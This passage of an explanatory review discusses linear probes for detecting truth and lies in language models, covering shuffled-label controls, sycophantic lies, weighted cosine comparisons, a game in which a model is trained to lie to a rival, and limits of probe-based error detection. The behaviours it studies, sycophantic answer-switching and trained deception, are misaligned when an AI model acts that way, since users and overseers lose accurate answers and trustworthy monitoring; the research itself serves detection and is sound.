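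Shuffling the labels also shows how much choosing the best layer can inflate a score. In *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction*, a direction calculated without training a classifier reached an AUROC of 0.938 on true and false statements. With shuffled labels, the same procedure averaged 0.588, which is far lower but still above the chance level of 0.5 because the procedure picks the best of many layers.

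### Why fine-tuning is weaker evidence

A linear probe can only combine numbers that the frozen model has already computed. Fine-tuning can change how the model computes them, so it can create the feature that the classifier detects. In the extreme case, a researcher could start with a network of random weights and, with enough labels, train it to represent a property that it did not represent before training.

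Hewitt and Liang's reasoning applies even more strongly to fine-tuned models, though they did not test any. LoRA trains far more parameters than a linear probe has, and those parameters can change every layer. A fine-tuned classifier may therefore detect errors better than a probe and still be weaker evidence of what the original model represented.

A fine-tuned detector that works on unfamiliar questions must draw partly on facts already stored in the original model's weights. But its success doesn't show that the original model compared its answer with those facts. A model may store the fact that Canberra is the capital of Australia and still not use it to check the word "Sydney" until fine-tuning trains it to do so.

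A more informative check is to apply the original model's probe to the fine-tuned model's activations. When Liu and colleagues did this, the probe was more accurate than it had been on the original model's activations, which suggests that fine-tuning strengthened an existing feature instead of creating a new one.

Adding a question creates a milder version of the same problem. A probe that reads the activation after the question shows what the model can compute when asked, which may differ from what it computed while answering.

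### Five kinds of truth and two kinds of lie

*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* tests how widely a truth direction applies. Its main experiments use Llama-3.3-70B and statements of five kinds:

- definitions, such as "A triangle has three sides"
- empirical facts, such as the boiling point of water
- logical inferences
- facts within fiction, such as "Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor"
- judgements about whether an action is wrong

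Linear probes trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the others. For example, the probe trained on definitions had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical facts.

The same probes failed on sycophantic lies, in which a model gives up its own answer to agree with the user. To produce these, the researchers asked the model multiple-choice questions about science and mathematics, then asked them again with a biography of an expert user who preferred a particular answer. The model switched to the user's answer in 8.5% of cases. The researchers paired each switch with a case in which the user preferred the model's original answer and the model kept it.

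Probes trained on ordinary statements had an AUROC of about 0.55 on these pairs. The AUROC was similar when the researchers kept only questions the model had originally answered correctly, where every switch produced a wrong answer. The probes therefore failed to detect false answers, not just insincere ones.

The format may have contributed, because a reply such as "I believe the best answer is (D)" is very different from a plain statement of fact, but it can't be the whole explanation. In a separate comparison that used the same format for both versions of the 70B model, probes trained on four of the five kinds of truth had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lies with the base version and 0.62 with the chat version. Chat training therefore seems to move sycophantic lies further from other falsehoods in activation space.

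Another test separates literal truth from what the user expects. The researchers asked the model to pretend to be a dishonest person and paired this prompt with true and false statements. Because the user expects false statements here, they labeled true statements as lies and false ones as honest. A probe trained on these labels had an AUROC of about 0.28 when tested on ordinary statements.

If the probe had learned to detect broken expectations, it should have scored near 1 on ordinary statements, where the user expects the truth and a false statement breaks that expectation. Its score of 0.28 is closer to the score near 0 expected from a literal-truth probe with its labels reversed, which would give true statements high scores for lying. In the reverse test, ordinary truth probes scored near chance on the dishonest-person data, so they tracked neither property cleanly.

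A single linear probe trained on all of these datasets together did well on every one. The study calls the result a general truth direction, but the direction can't follow literal truth alone, because the probe had to score true statements as lies in one dataset and as honest in the others. It must detect something closer to honesty in context, so an operator looking for factual errors may not want this probe.

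### Comparing directions

Researchers often compare truth directions by the angle between them. The cosine of this angle is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* argues that this measure is misleading because activations vary far more along some directions than others. It proposes a weighted version:

cos_Σ(a, b) = aᵀΣb / (√(aᵀΣa) · √(bᵀΣb))

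Here a and b are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, which records how much each entry varies and how the entries vary together.

Take the directions (1, 1) and (1, −1), and suppose that the two entries of the activation vary independently, with variances of 100 and 1. The plain cosine is (1 × 1 + 1 × (−1))/2 = 0. The weighted one is

(100 − 1) / (√101 · √101) = 99/101 = 0.98

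The two probes' directions are at right angles, but their scores are almost the same because nearly all the variation is in the first entry, which both probes give the same weight. The weighted cosine is the correlation between their scores on the test data.

Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine explained 98% of the variation in how well a probe trained on one dataset worked on the other, while the plain cosine explained 56%. The weighted cosine's result is partly guaranteed, because two probes with almost perfectly correlated scores must rank the statements in almost the same order. Calculating it also requires a probe already fitted to the test dataset, so an operator can't use it to predict performance on unlabeled data.

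The weighted measure nevertheless weakens a common argument for separate truth directions. *Correctness Is a Direction* (Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues, 2026) calculated directions for correct answers to science questions (ARC-Challenge), school biology questions (from MMLU) and questions about misconceptions (TruthfulQA). In two small models, all the plain cosines between these directions were between −0.15 and 0.15, and the paper concluded that models keep these kinds of correctness in independent parts of activation space.

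The transfer results suggest that two directions with a cosine near 0 can still detect related things. The direction for science questions beat the model's answer probabilities by 6 to 20 percentage points on related MMLU subjects. This transfer should have failed if a cosine near 0 always meant that two directions detected unrelated things. The same direction did fail on TruthfulQA, and that failure is evidence of a difference that the angle alone does not provide.

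*The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) also relies on unweighted angles. It fits separate directions for "true" and "false" and finds that they aren't exact opposites, which suggests that a single axis is too simple. This could be right, but the angles would be much the same if the directions differed mainly along dimensions where activations hardly vary.

A model may have more than one direction that works on every dataset. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* trained a probe on all its datasets, removed the probe's direction from the activations, trained another and repeated the process. The first five directions, all at right angles to one another, were each accurate across the datasets. After removing the shared directions, the paper also found directions that worked on one dataset and were close to chance on the others. General and specific directions can therefore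 exist in the same model, so a probe's failure to transfer to other datasets doesn't prove that the model lacks a general direction.

### When two properties always agree

If two properties agree on every training example, their labels are identical. *The Truth Was Never Gone* calls this perfect aliasing and demonstrates it with a game. The prompt gives the model a secret number, 0 or 1, and training rewards the model for telling an ally that number and a rival the other number.

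| Listener | True number | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ally | 0 | 0 |
| Ally | 1 | 1 |
| Rival | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 1 | 0 |

A probe trained only on conversations with allies receives the same labels whether the researcher intends it to detect the true number or the model's answer. The resulting probe is therefore the same in both cases, and researchers can't tell from the training data which property it has learned.

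Conversations with rivals show whether a probe tracks the true number or the model's answer, because the answer there is always the opposite of the true number. A probe's AUROC for the true number and its AUROC for the answer therefore add up to 1. For Gemma-2-9B, the probe's average AUROC was 0.006 for the true number and 0.994 for the answer. A probe trained on conversations with both listeners recovered the true number perfectly, so the low score did not mean that the model had stopped representing the truth.

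When two properties coincide in the training data, a probe may learn either one. In an experiment with Llama-3.1-8B, two probes each classified every test conversation with an ally correctly. On the same conversations with rivals, one had an AUROC of 0.080 for the true number and the other 0.986. The only difference was the instructions the researcher gave the model when fitting each probe. Perfect validation results therefore don't show how a probe will perform when the properties differ.

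The game is much simpler than real error detection because the prompt contains the true number. The successful probe may only have read a copy of that number, whereas a model that makes an honest mistake may never have had the right answer.

The same problem can arise with factual statements. If researchers use only facts that a model answers correctly, the true statements are also the ones the model treats as true. A probe trained on these facts may learn to detect what the model treats as true, and it would then classify false statements as true whenever the model does. Training on the model's own answers, labeled for correctness, avoids this problem because the data include false answers that the model treats as true. Errors in these data still tend to occur with other properties, such as obscurity, which a probe could detect instead.

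Armstrong and colleagues give a simple example of aliasing in answer selection. They first calculated a direction by comparing questions followed by a correct answer with the same questions followed by nothing, so "correct" always coincided with "contains an answer". For Gemma-2-2B, selecting answers with this direction gave the right option in only 27.6% of science questions, compared with 44.4% using the model's answer probabilities. When they compared correct answers with wrong ones instead, accuracy rose to 66.5%.

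### Errors that resemble correct recall

Even a detector trained on correctness labels may not track truth if the model's activations are similar for right and wrong answers. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) divides factual errors into two kinds. In an unassociated hallucination, the answer has no strong link to the subject of the question, as when a model invents a birthplace for a poet it has no information about. In an associated hallucination, the model relies on a strong but misleading link, as when it names Sydney as Australia's capital because the city and country often appear together.

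The study finds that associated hallucinations involve much the same internal recall process as correct answers. It concludes that internal states mainly reflect whether the model is recalling knowledge, not whether the result is true. A probe may therefore flag the invented birthplace because normal recall is missing, but give "Sydney" a low error score because the model recalled it in the usual way.

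This agrees with the results of Tan and colleagues, whose probes did worse on errors that a model makes consistently than on errors that vary, though still much better than chance. If consistent errors are mostly associated hallucinations, either the activations for these errors differ somewhat from those for correct answers, or the probes used other clues, such as whether the topic is one where misconceptions are common.

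Fine-tuning can help with such errors only if the weights contain something that contradicts the answer. For example, a model may name Sydney as Australia's capital because it strongly associates the two, but also store the fact that Australia's parliament meets in Canberra. Fine-tuning could then train it to use that fact when judging the answer. If everything the model has stored on the question supports Sydney, a detector built on it can rely only on general signs of error.

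### Detecting errors without a representation of truth

A probe can turn a model's activations into accurate error scores that don't correspond to anything the model represents. Levinstein and Herrmann illustrate this with an investor whose uncle is always wrong about stock prices. The investor can forecast accurately by reversing the uncle's predictions, but the uncle doesn't believe those forecasts.

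The philosopher Harding proposed three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent a property. The pattern must carry information about the property, the model must use the pattern, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the property. A probe's accuracy on new data is evidence only for the first condition. Testing the second requires experiments that change the activations, such as those of Marks and Tegmark.

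A direction can be useful for detection even if shifting a model's activations along it doesn't make the model more truthful. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* measured how shifting Llama-3.1-8B's activations along several directions while it answered factual questions changed the log probability of the correct answer relative to a wrong one. Directions specific to one dataset increased this margin by 0.05 on average, but the general direction, which worked across the most datasets, reduced it by 0.07. These effects are small, and the general direction also reflected sycophancy, which had little to do with the questions.

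If a model's representation of truth can be wrong, as in the third condition, a probe that reads it perfectly will still miss every error in which the model represents its false answer as true. A detector that picks up doubt, unfamiliar names or difficult topics may catch more of these errors, even though it measures the model's representation of truth less accurately.

An operator who can grade a representative sample of answers can choose between a probe and a fine-tuned classifier by comparing how many errors each catches at an acceptable rate of false alarms, regardless of which one detects truth. A researcher studying what the original model represents has reason to prefer a linear probe with suitable controls, even if fine-tuning gives a higher AUROC.

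Whether a probe detects truth or something that accompanies it matters when nobody can grade the answers, as with a claim that experts haven't settled. A probe that detects truth could still be useful there, but one that detects expert agreement could not. Tests on settled questions can't distinguish the two probes, because experts agree on the truth in those cases.
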